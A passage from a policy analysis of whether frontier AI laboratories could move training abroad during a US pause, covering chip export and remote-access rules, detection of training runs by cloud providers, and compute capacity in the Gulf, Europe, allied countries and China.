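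An earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act passed the House in 2024 and stalled in the Senate. The Senate had not passed the new version by mid-November 2026 either, but the Megaspeed scandal revived interest in it. Eastland reports that by early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, has provisions against Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centers. Senator David McCormick, who sponsors the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act, backs those provisions, so Congress may enact part of what his bill proposes through the AI Overwatch Act.

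A government enforcing a pause could perhaps use the Act as it stands. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), the Commerce Department could require a licence where remote use might pose a serious risk to American security or foreign policy. A frontier training run that Congress had just banned as dangerous would seem to meet that test. But the sponsors aimed the bill at foreign adversaries, so a laboratory in France could argue in court that Congress never meant the law to apply to it.

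The main argument for the bill is that it makes no sense to forbid the sale of a chip but allow its use over a network. The same argument applies to a pause, because a ban on selling chips to relocated laboratories would achieve little if they could rent the same chips elsewhere.

Tan also sets out the case against regulating cloud access:

- Providers would have to vet their customers, which costs money and might push foreign data centers towards Chinese chips.
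- China could retaliate by withholding rare-earth magnets, since it makes 93% of the world's supply.
- American intelligence agencies might lose a view of what Chinese developers are doing on American clouds.
- The United States can use the measure only once, so it may do better to keep it in reserve.

Some of these objections are weaker in a pause. A government that thought frontier AI dangerous enough to halt at home would have little reason to hold back its strongest measure. Chinese chipmakers also have too few chips to supply many foreign data centers soon, as Tan acknowledges. The burden on providers would depend on how many customers they had to check, and very few customers rent enough chips for a frontier run. Host governments would remain a problem, because they already resent American control over data centers on their soil and would also lose a wealthy tenant.

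### Could a provider recognise a frontier training run?

The rules in force depend mainly on where the customer is headquartered, so they would not stop a French laboratory run by emigrated Americans. BIS came closest to a rule about training itself in a May 2025 policy statement, summarised by Mondaq. Under that statement, training AI models for companies from China and other embargoed countries is a warning sign of military or weapons use, so it too depends on where the customer comes from. A pause would need a rule that covers training runs regardless of who orders them.

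Cloud providers generally say that they do not monitor what their customers compute, partly to protect privacy, but Tan writes that they have the technical means. They may be able to rule out frontier training by most customers from billing records alone, which show how many chips each customer has and for how long. Together, these limit the size of any training run. A customer with 5,000 H100s for 90 days could complete about a thirtieth of the Grok 4 run at the usual 40% of peak speed. A customer with 160,000 for the same period could train a frontier model, but few customers are that large, so a provider could question each of them.

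It is harder to tell what such a customer is doing. A company that serves a model to the public exchanges data with many users, and its traffic rises and falls with their habits. In an ordinary training run, the chips mostly exchange data with one another for weeks. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to tell apart, because the chips spend much of their time generating answers, as they do when serving users. The provider could ask to see code or records, but a landlord who supplies only space, power and cooling for the tenant's own servers may see little beyond how much electricity they use.

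Tan describes how customers could hide by spreading the work over several data centers, renting through shell companies and disguising their location. Each provider might then see only a mid-sized customer. Tan suggests auditing any renter who uses more than a set amount of computing power. To catch a team that had split its order, a government would have to combine the records of many providers, including foreign ones that don't have to report to it.

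Providers would also have to want to know what their customers were doing. A duty to report very large training runs would probably work for an American hyperscaler, which has thousands of other customers and much to lose at home. Datasection, by contrast, would say publicly only that it had a "large customer". An honest report could bankrupt a foreign provider that has borrowed to build a site for one customer, so the US government would probably need the host government's inspectors to find out what the chips were doing.

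## Could the Gulf states take the work in?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia want a large AI industry and have cheap energy, empty land and state funds that can pay for chips. But most of the data centers a relocated laboratory would need there don't exist yet. In October 2026 the Middle East had about 1 GW of data centers running, 2.2 GW under construction and 12 GW planned, according to figures from the property company JLL that EnterpriseAM cites. Those totals cover all data centers, not only those with AI chips.

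### Running, under construction and announced

The largest project is the UAE-US AI Campus near Abu Dhabi, a plan for 5 GW of data centers that the two governments announced in May 2025. Its first phase is a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE, and the rest is still only planned, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). The Emirati company G42 is developing the cluster for OpenAI, as Sky News Arabia's *جي 42" تبدأ مرحلة التنفيذ الكامل لمشاريع الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports, with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42.

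The first 200 MW should open before the end of 2026. By August the builder, Khazna, had enclosed two 100 MW buildings and expected to hand them over that year, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). At the power per chip in the Grok 4 example, 200 MW could run the equivalent of 175,000 to 250,000 H100s, depending on whether the 200 MW includes cooling. That is enough to repeat the Grok 4 run in 90 days, but well short of the 500,000 to 1 million a laboratory would need to match today's best models. The full gigawatt would reach that level. The whole campus could run the equivalent of more than 4 million, enough for a laboratory to keep advancing at the recent pace.

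The chips have been slow to arrive. In October 2025 Washington approved exports to the UAE only for American companies such as Oracle, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). A month later it let G42 and Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. On 6 May 2026 Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said that none of G42's chips had been delivered, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Experts Weigh Risks of U.S.-Gulf Alliances in Global AI Race* (2026). Two days later the UAE's ambassador in Washington announced the first batch but did not say how many chips it contained, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026).

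If G42 has since received all 35,000 chips, it has the equivalent of about 88,000 H100s, because a GB300 is about as fast as a GB200 in 16-bit arithmetic. Those chips could repeat the Grok 4 run in five and a half months. But they would use only about 70 MW, and some may be the same chips G42 is installing for OpenAI.

Without its largest planned sites, the UAE still had 0.6 million H100-equivalents in the 2025 ranking that put it second in the world. Most of those must have been plans too, judging by the country's electricity use. Even efficient GB200s with that much computing power would draw nearly 500 MW, but all the UAE's data centers together averaged about 340 MW in 2025, based on consumption figures from Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm, in The National.

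The UAE will have to add a lot of power for the campus. At full load, Stargate's first gigawatt would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centers do now, and the whole campus would raise national consumption by a quarter. State companies are building a solar and battery plant that should supply 1 GW around the clock from 2027, and a 1 GW gas plant for data centers. Because the state plans the power stations, the grid and much of the demand together, it can probably connect a large site faster than an American developer who has to wait years in a queue.

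Saudi Arabia is further behind. Humain had Nvidia and AMD systems running by September, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*, but its latest order is small. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that the order covers about 27,000 Nvidia chips, and that installation of only 6,000 was due to start this year. The other 21,000 would follow from mid-2027 if the companies sign final agreements. In late 2025 Humain talked of deploying up to 600,000 Nvidia units within three years, according to Amwal's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA*, so the order is less than 5% of the plan.

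| Project | Status in late 2026 | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first two buildings | Due to open this year | 200 MW |
| Stargate UAE, remainder | Part of the phase under way | 800 MW |
| Rest of the Abu Dhabi campus | On paper | 4,000 MW |
| Humain's latest Nvidia order, first part | Installation due to begin | 14 MW |
| Humain's latest Nvidia order, second part | Planned from mid-2027 | 70 MW |
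| Oxagon, on the Saudi coast, initial part | Under construction | 100 MW |
| Humain's site for xAI | Announced | 500 MW |

Humain's target for 2027 is 1.7 GW, about twenty times the size of that order. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) explains that Humain wants signed customers before it builds and is trying to rely less on its shareholders' money. Humain would therefore welcome a well-funded laboratory as a tenant, but the laboratory might wait a long time for its chips. Nebius, a cloud company that has reserved half of the first 100 MW at Oxagon under a preliminary agreement, would not start moving in until late 2027.

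### What the war damaged

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In March, drones hit two of Amazon Web Services' three zones, or groups of data centers, in the UAE. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut the power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*.

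In September Amazon gave up on restoring one of its UAE zones and its entire Bahrain region. Data that customers had stored only there is permanently lost (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). Most customers in the UAE zone had already moved elsewhere by restoring backups or copying the data they could still reach (The National, *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network*, 2026).

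A laboratory could protect its models the same way, by regularly saving copies abroad. Its chips would be much harder to replace. A team that lost the $4.8 billion of H100s in the Grok 4 example would need new American chips, possibly from a government that had opposed its work.

Iran has already named Stargate UAE as a possible target. In April its armed forces published a video with a map of the site, which is near an air base that hosts American troops. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, officials now expect to spread the later phases of the campus across the country, put some facilities underground and add air defences. G42 says that work is progressing as planned, and Khazna says that its existing data centers in the UAE kept running throughout the fighting.

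Dispersal would make the campus less useful for frontier training, but the first phase is likely to stay in one place. A single 1 GW site would be among the largest in the world and could hold an entire leading training run, but it would also be the most obvious target. Saudi Arabia is also within range. On 10 October an attack by the Houthis, an Iranian-backed Yemeni group, killed at least 13 people at Riyadh's airport. The researchers could work from Europe or Asia.

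### The terms of American permission

Washington has given the UAE better access to chips than any other Gulf state, partly in return for its help in the war. The UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran and intercepted hundreds of missiles, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. In July 2026 BIS moved the country into a group with America's close allies. It kept the licence requirement for advanced AI chips, but the new rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, exempts three kinds of recipient:

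- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or the agencies' contractors.
- G42 and its cloud division, Core42, until 6 April 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Anthropic is not on the list, but it or any other company in the UAE can apply to join, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide. BIS also promises to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, which has put money into OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The November rule on remote access keeps both the UAE licence requirement and the exception for approved recipients, according to Holland & Knight.

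To keep their status after 6 April, G42 and Core42 must either become American companies or apply to BIS. The rule doesn't explain what becoming an American company means, which could be registering in an American state, selling a majority stake, or placing the most sensitive parts of the business under a separate American board. American export control experts told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a condition (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026). Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become mostly American-owned, and it has held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, thinks Abu Dhabi is more likely to keep the status than to restructure the company for it.

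Saudi Arabia has no such status. Humain buys chips under a licence that Washington can revoke for a particular product or user, and Park warns that it "may be ephemeral".

### Who could use the Abu Dhabi clusters in a pause?

If Washington halted frontier development and wanted the halt to hold abroad, OpenAI could not train new models at Stargate UAE, because an American pause law would presumably bind it wherever its chips were. The same goes for Oracle, Microsoft and the other American companies on the list. These companies could still serve their existing models from Abu Dhabi, so the clusters would not necessarily be idle.

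A team of emigrated researchers might turn to G42 instead. G42 would need a licence to sell them chips, since the July rule exempts a transfer only when every end user is on the approved list. It is less clear whether a customer who only rents the chips counts as an end user. BIS could settle the matter by adding a condition on frontier training, without withdrawing the UAE's privileges. The July rule still requires approved companies to obey BIS's controls on how chips are used, including the November rule on Chinese customers.

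American officials would have a fair chance of noticing forbidden work. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE. In February G42 announced plans to track its chips cryptographically and verify who uses them, and an American official told Congress that this could give policymakers "total transparency" (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). But the plan was voluntary and meant to keep chips away from China. It might alert officials to a new tenant, but not necessarily to what the tenant was computing.

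If G42 went ahead anyway, BIS could let its approval lapse in April or cancel it sooner. G42 also has assets in the United States through Core42, which is expanding a New York site from 18 MW to 60 MW and has leased another 20 MW in Minneapolis. If G42 does become an American company, the pause law would probably apply to it directly, and a relocated team would lose the most obvious Emirati company to host it. The Emirati government would therefore have a good reason to keep G42 Emirati if it saw a pause coming.

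The UAE government has more room to act. Its agencies' approval has no expiry date, so an agency could acquire chips and hire the researchers as its own staff. The government could also take over the clusters on its territory, and the chips would keep working for years. But it would risk its future chip supply and its security ties with the United States while Iran still threatened its data centers. The ambassador said in May that the UAE was "all in on American tech". An open break with the United States over a frontier laboratory therefore looks unlikely.

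Washington might not object if the pause came from another jurisdiction, such as California or the EU. OpenAI could then train in Abu Dhabi, though it would find more chips in Texas.

A more serious leak could follow if Congress imposed a pause over the president's veto and he declined to use his export powers to support it. The law would still bind American companies, but G42 could keep buying chips without a licence until April, and perhaps for longer, and MGX could pay for a new laboratory to use them. President Trump's administration has already chosen to supply the UAE with chips, and an Abu Dhabi investment company paid $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, his family's cryptocurrency firm. Democrats call the deal a conflict of interest, which the White House denies, and they said before the midterms that they would investigate it if they won Congress.

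### Independence or dependence?

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, believes the Gulf is gradually gaining control over its own AI. He told EnterpriseAM that the region has open-source models, abundant energy and disciplined investors, and that no single foreign power will be able to block it completely. He says the way to gain that control is to build data centers for American companies, because those companies come to depend on the Gulf as well. He doubts that a Democratic Congress would reverse the partnership.

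The same facts also give reason to doubt that the Gulf states could take the work in. The chips in these projects are American and need American permission, and much of the software that runs on them is also American. Buying from a different supplier would not help, since chips from AMD and Qualcomm need the same approvals as Nvidia's. The planned tenants are largely American too. Of the 84 MW in Humain's latest order, 50 MW is for an unnamed American client.

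For a relocated laboratory, the supply of new chips matters more than energy or money, and the Gulf clearly depends on the United States for that supply. Soliman's argument becomes stronger as chips accumulate in the Gulf, because Washington can refuse new shipments far more easily than it can recover chips already delivered. The UAE could rebuild a year-old model with the quantities approved for G42 by late 2025. A completed Stargate UAE would put the country in a much stronger bargaining position and leave the United States with less to threaten it with.

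Chinese chips might eventually offer an alternative to American ones, and the two countries have approached China differently. In the UAE, G42 sold its Huawei interests to reassure Washington, while Huawei has run a cloud business in Saudi Arabia since 2023. But a Gulf state that used Huawei's AI chips would risk breaking American export rules, and might lose its supply of Nvidia chips long before it had enough Chinese ones to replace them.

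### The Gulf's own laboratories

Researchers could also join an existing laboratory in the Gulf. The UAE's closest candidate is the state-backed Institute of Foundation Models. David Bellamy, a scientist there, estimates that its model is about six months behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's. If he is right, researchers would have a far better starting point there than at a new laboratory. However, he was assessing his own employer's model, and he gave the estimate to NPR while arguing against a freeze.

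The July rule doesn't name the institute as an approved recipient. Unless the institute counts as a government agency, it would need a licence for its own chips in the UAE or have to use someone else's. A few experienced Americans could still help it a good deal, because they would know which experiments to skip.

Humain is further from the frontier. Its main product is an Arabic chatbot based on its own model, ALLaM, which it has been training using open models from Nvidia. It has also agreed to work with the French company Mistral to develop AI for Saudi Arabia and the wider region. Frontier researchers who moved to Riyadh would find money and, in time, chips, but they would have to build most of the laboratory themselves.

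The Institute of Foundation Models develops open-source AI. If it kept doing so after hiring people from OpenAI or Anthropic, anyone could download the results, including developers in China and in the country that had ordered the pause.

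## Could Europe, Canada or Asian allies host the work, and how soon?

A team that moved to Lyon or Osaka would be out of range of Iranian missiles, and France and Japan can buy American chips without a licence. But America's allies have few large clusters, and most allies need years to build a new one.

### What is already running

Europe has little computing power for its wealth. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, found that all the major European AI data centers on public record appeared to have less computing power combined than Amazon's New Carlisle campus. That campus has less than the about 1.1 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2. A European site with the 160,000 needed to repeat the Grok 4 run in 90 days would therefore hold more than a seventh of the continent's known total. Such a site may exist, but the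 public figures give no evidence of one.

Europe 2031, a scenario whose compute forecast builds on AI 2027's, puts the total power of European AI data centers at about 2 GW by the end of 2026. That is roughly ten times the power in the Grok 4 example. But the total includes every known site of 10 MW or more, many of them in the Nordic countries, so we can infer little from it about the size of the largest one.

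South Korea and Australia had no major AI cluster on public record in June 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. In Japan, the 5,000 Blackwell chips that Datasection installed in Osaka would need more than three years to complete the Grok 4 run. The data center company Colt runs a 100 MW site in Mumbai that could hold about 49,000 GB200s if Colt removed all its customers. Those chips could finish the run in four months. Malaysia, a large importer of American chips, may have more computing power, though the chips Megaspeed bought are not all in one place.

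Canada's largest projects are still at the planning stage. Developers have announced sites of 2.4 GW and 1.2 GW, and Meta and Anthropic also have proposals there, according to TechRadar's *We're going to keep it all in this country*. An American pause would presumably bind both companies in Canada too, so their sites would help a relocated team only if someone else took them over.

### Public and private plans

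The European Union's main public project is its AI Gigafactories programme, meant to support large computing clusters across the bloc. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest. That same month OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips. By December Abilene was running an estimated 100,000 GB200s, while the Commission was still preparing to invite formal proposals. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that construction had not begun on any of the gigafactories a year after the expressions of interest.

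Private companies have promised more. On 3 December 2026 the French developer Mistral and the Dutch machine maker ASML said they would jointly develop European computing capacity for training advanced models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026) reports that ASML has put €1.7 billion into Mistral. At the price Datasection paid, the 64,000 Blackwell chips for the Grok 4 run would cost about $3.5 billion. Mistral would therefore need other investors even if it spent all of ASML's money on chips.

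Europe 2031 estimates that Europe will have almost 21 GW of capacity by 2031, with gigawatt sites in France and Portugal, if developers carry out most of what they have announced. South Korea and India each have a 3 GW project planned. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the gigawatt projects in France and Australia to match, at best, what the industry leaders built years earlier.

Google's plan for Finland shows how easily such dates can slip. In September 2026 the company committed to spend €13 billion (about $15 billion) on AI infrastructure there in 2027 and 2028, with data centers in Hamina, Kajaani, Muhos and Vaala. Within a month, a Finnish agency ordered it to stop work at Muhos and Kajaani because it had cleared more than 300 hectares of forest without the required environmental assessment, according to Freedom Bunker's *In Massive Blow To Google, Trump Threatens “Tremendous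 Tax” On Companies* (2026). Journal de l'Économie's *Finlande, un chantier de data center Google suspendu après l’abattage illégal* reports that work has stopped at all four sites. Finnish police expect their criminal investigation of the Muhos site to continue into 2027, according to ChannelNews' *Enquête pénale en cours contre Google en Finlande*.

### What sets the pace

Getting electricity is the slowest step for most builders. The wait to connect a large site to the grid is roughly three years in Scotland and can be five years or more elsewhere in Britain. Germany's grid is so congested that some developers have reportedly turned to Belgium. More than half of South Korea's recent grid upgrades have run late.

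Part of the wait is for equipment. A large data center needs transformers to reduce the high voltage of long-distance lines to a level it can use. Manufacturers build the biggest ones to order. Before the pandemic, delivery in North America took one year. It now takes more than two years on average and can take five. A developer can avoid some of this wait by installing gas turbines on site and connecting to the grid later, though turbines are also in demand.

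Permits come before all this, and lacking one can stop a project that has money and power, as Google found. Neighbours can also slow a project down. In Queensland, 595 public submissions opposed or asked to delay a site that a developer wants to build with Anthropic as its main tenant, according to Information Age's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat*.

Chips are usually the last part of a new data centre to arrive. Their supply depends on the factories that print the circuits, but also on high-bandwidth memory, which feeds each AI chip data quickly, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. Both memory and packaging are in short supply. According to Europe 2031, the whole supply chain is already running close to capacity, so a new European cluster mostly takes chips that would have gone elsewhere. An American pause could ease this shortage if American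 laboratories cut their orders, but it would not speed up the construction of the substations that a data centre in Germany, for example, would need.

### Where builders go

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the value of a 100 MW AI data center in ten countries over twelve years, plus its remaining value at the end. They accounted for chip, construction and electricity costs, taxes, the opening date and revenue from selling computing power. A one-year delay would cost an American site $543 million, or about 5.5% of its roughly $10 billion value.

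At full capacity such a site earns nearly $200 million a month, so a year's delay postpones more than $2 billion of revenue. The loss is smaller than that because most of the money still arrives, only later. But it exceeds the cost of any other setback they considered:

| Change to a 100 MW American site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity at double the price | $441 million |
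| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| A 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan | $172 million |

Chips and servers cost about the same everywhere and make up most of the investment, so cheap land or labour makes little difference. The best location for a builder is the one where a data centre can start operating soonest. The estimated time from project approval to first operation is 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The UAE and the United States therefore rank first and second, and Germany last. If projects in the United States took a year longer, it would fall behind Finland, India and Canada.

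The ranking is less certain than it looks because much of the relevant data is secret and the base case leaves out the war with Iran. In the study's scenario of a long war, the UAE falls to sixth place.

The study also doesn't cover a pause, but one of its results is relevant. A 5% rise in revenue adds about 8.5% to a site's value, while the UAE's lead over the United States is worth only 3.5%, so a small change in revenue can outweigh the advantage of location. If an American pause cut what data centers in the United States could earn by even a few percent, builders would have a reason to look abroad. They would still want to know who would rent the site after the pause ended and their tenant moved back to the United States.

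### Six months, two years or five

A 200 MW cluster could hold about 100,000 GB200s and complete Grok 4's training run in roughly two months. Under good conditions, a company can build one quickly. At Abilene, OpenAI powered up the first 147 MW in thirteen months, and the site had passed 200 MW about six months after the first chips arrived. But Colt took six years to go from buying land in Mumbai to opening its 100 MW site there.

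The Carnegie estimates start only when a project has its main permits and a plan for power. They also end at first operation, and reaching full capacity takes roughly another year. Adding that year gives the following rough times for 200 MW, which assume that the chips are available:

| Starting point | Time to a full cluster | Six-month pause | Two-year pause | Five-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
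| Finished building with power | About 6 months | Ready as the pause ends | 18 months of use | Over 4 years of use |
| Approved site, very fast builder | 13–24 months | Too late | Up to 11 months of use | 3 years or more |
| Approved site, typical ally | 3–4 years | Too late | Too late | 1–2 years of use |
| Approved site, Germany or South Korea | About 4½ years | Too late | Too late | About 6 months of use |

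A team might save some months by using part of a cluster before the rest is ready. If it still had to find land and get permits, that would add at least as many months, and probably more.

During a six-month pause, a relocated team could therefore use only clusters that already existed. A two-year pause would leave time to equip an empty building or finish a site that someone else had started. An American pause might leave American companies with half-built sites abroad that they had less use for. A team that found one might train a model like Grok 4 within the two years. Matching today's best models would take two to four such clusters, and a laboratory starting from bare land would probably need a five-year pause to do it.

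Some governments are trying to shorten these times. France has identified ready-made sites for large AI data centers. An expert report published by Finland's foreign ministry proposes arranging permits and grid connections in advance at 50 sites, so that a tenant could have power within six months, according to United Daily News' *芬蘭搶AI籌碼*. If Finland prepared these sites, work halted by a two-year pause could move abroad much more easily.

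### Trump's threat to tax data centers abroad

On 20 November 2026 President Trump said he would put "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers in other countries. AP reports that he gave no rate or starting date and admitted he hadn't yet told his officials. He also said his administration would not allow a planned site in Finland (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*).

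Trump may not be able to impose the tax himself. IBTimes UK's *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* (2026) points out that only Congress can create a federal tax, although it can delegate some powers, and that Trump named no law that would let him act. A tariff would fit badly because a data center in Finland is not an import. Fakti.bg's *Trump threatens ‘huge tax’ on data centers abroad* described the plan a few days later as a political threat with no specific proposal behind it. No tax had followed by early December.

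The plan also seems inconsistent with the administration's support for the Abu Dhabi campus. Foreign governments have reacted calmly. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said his country still wanted the investment. In September, when Trump first complained about Google's project, Finland's prime minister said he was not "very worried" (Suopanki, 2026, *Pääministeri Orpo ei usko Googlen vetäytyvän Suomen-investoinneista Trumpin vuoksi*).

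If Congress passed such a tax, it would have mixed effects on a relocated team. American companies would build less abroad, leaving fewer chips for the team to rent. But a laboratory registered in France would not be an American company, and it would face less competition for land and grid connections. It is unclear whether the tax would apply to sites that American companies only lease.

### Would a government want the laboratory?

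European leaders badly want their own AI companies. At the Paris meeting where Mistral and ASML announced their project, President Macron said Europe had no choice but to accelerate. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen complained that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technology over the past year. For a government with these concerns, a team from OpenAI or Anthropic would be a rare chance to catch up.

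The Finnish experts suggest that Finland should offer data center sites to the companies that promise the most research investment, and require them to open research facilities and create research jobs. A frontier laboratory could meet those terms more easily than a company that wants only cheap power. But their report advises Finland against building its own large general-purpose models and against offering discounted electricity.

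A host country would also have to persuade its voters to accept the data centers. In Finland, data centers could raise electricity use by about 40% in five years, and the government is considering a law before the spring election that would give them the lowest priority for power. Under such a law, a relocated laboratory asking for 200 MW would have the same low priority.

A government could also refuse to host the work because it feared the technology, especially if the United States shared evidence of the danger that had prompted the pause. European governments showed little sign of such fear when they ruled out a halt in September, but that might change after an accident serious enough to make the United States stop.

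Dependence on American companies would probably restrain allied governments sooner. In Finland, for example, planned and started data center investment exceeds €67 billion. American firms lead most of it, and nearly all the chips are American designs. A government that hosted one laboratory against Washington's wishes would put much of this investment and chip supply at risk.

Allies do sometimes resist American restrictions. IO+ reports that France and the Netherlands strongly oppose the MATCH Act, an American bill that would further restrict ASML's sales to China. But they are defending the existing business of Europe's most important technology company. A newly arrived laboratory would have less political support, unless it had already become part of a company like Mistral.

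### What nine American partners pledged

On 15 November 2026, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE joined the United States in signing the San Francisco Declaration. According to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), they promise to protect the "sensitive technologies" behind AI, including goods, software, materials and knowledge, as well as critical infrastructure such as ports, power supplies and computer networks.

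The declaration is aimed at theft and smuggling. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that it counts a technology as sensitive if its theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by "hostile actors" would give them a significant military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage over the signatories. American researchers who move to Tokyo to work for a Japanese company would be hard to class as hostile actors in that sense. A team that took its former employer's model weights would be at greater risk, because the US government could call that theft and ask Japan to help.

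None of the commitments that the State Department described limits AI development or requires one country to enforce another's pause. The signatories agree to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies", and a halt ordered by Congress would not be a Japanese policy unless Japan adopted it. The proposed working groups would promote innovation and the use of AI as well as security. The United States could use one of these groups to ask for help with a pause, but the other signatories could refuse.

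Pax Silica, the group behind the declaration, is an American initiative on technology supply chains. Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics fault it for being non-binding and leaving out Canada. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign the declaration a week after the others, according to *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026). Canada, which is close to the United States and ranks among the more attractive countries in the Carnegie study, has made no such promise.

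## Could China take the work in, or gain without anyone moving?

China makes some of its own AI chips, so the United States could not cut off a laboratory there from chips as it could one in Abu Dhabi or Lyon. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate China ahead of the G7 countries and their partners in energy and level with them in AI models, but judge those countries dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. A team that moved to China would probably find enough electricity but struggle to get chips.

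### How many chips China makes

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's output this year is about 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's would be less than 4% of that, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range.

What holds Huawei back at present is high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign units of it before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out this year. It therefore estimated Huawei's output by asking how many chips each source of memory could support:

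| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Half of these chips are 950PRs, which are poorly suited to training. Huawei designed them for the first stage of running a finished model, when the chip processes the user's prompt and slow memory matters less. Each 950 has about half the speed of an H100, so excluding the 950PRs leaves about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

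Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2028 chip output from forecasts of how many silicon wafers CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will devote to high-bandwidth memory. It assumed that Huawei would get 65% of that memory, since other Chinese chip designers want it too, and calculated how many chips the memory could supply. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei would make just under 1 million H100-equivalents that year, about 1% of Nvidia's expected output. Even if smugglers brought in ten times as much memory as Huawei got at home, which Epoch AI thinks implausible, Huawei's output would reach only 11% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes much higher production, with 4 million Huawei chips in 2027, and still puts Huawei at 2% of Nvidia's computing power that year.

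These percentages fall mainly because Nvidia keeps growing. Huawei's output hardly changes between 2026 and 2028, and for a team that wants to pass a frozen frontier, that output matters more than the percentage. A million H100-equivalents a year would be enough for one laboratory to match today's best models, if it got all of them and could make them work.

Training models on Chinese chips is hard. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham examines more recent claims of success. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips, and DeepSeek says it optimised its V4 model for Ascend. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*,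 Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least a few more years, but to accept the extra cost of Chinese ones when they can't get anything better.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is about 7% of the computing power at Colossus 2. At 40% of peak speed, the whole site would need six months to repeat the Grok 4 run. At 20%, a more likely rate for Chinese chips, it would need almost a year.

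Epoch AI estimated this largely from satellite images. A building's cooling equipment indicates how much power its computers can use, and blurred fans and parked cars suggest that it is operating. Epoch AI combined this evidence with company disclosures and the efficiency of the chips it thinks Huawei installed, then adjusted for empty racks, because only about 76% of the server racks in the area are reportedly occupied. A wrong guess about the type of chip or the empty racks would change the estimate considerably, but hardly enough to bring Horinger near Colossus 2.

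The Horinger site draws 170 MW, more than two and a half times what GB200s would need for the same computing power. Epoch AI projects that it will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. The size of the world's largest AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so Horinger will fall further behind unless a pause stops Americans from building.

### Counting smuggled chips

Smuggled chips may supply a third of China's computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the trade from both ends and reached a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025.

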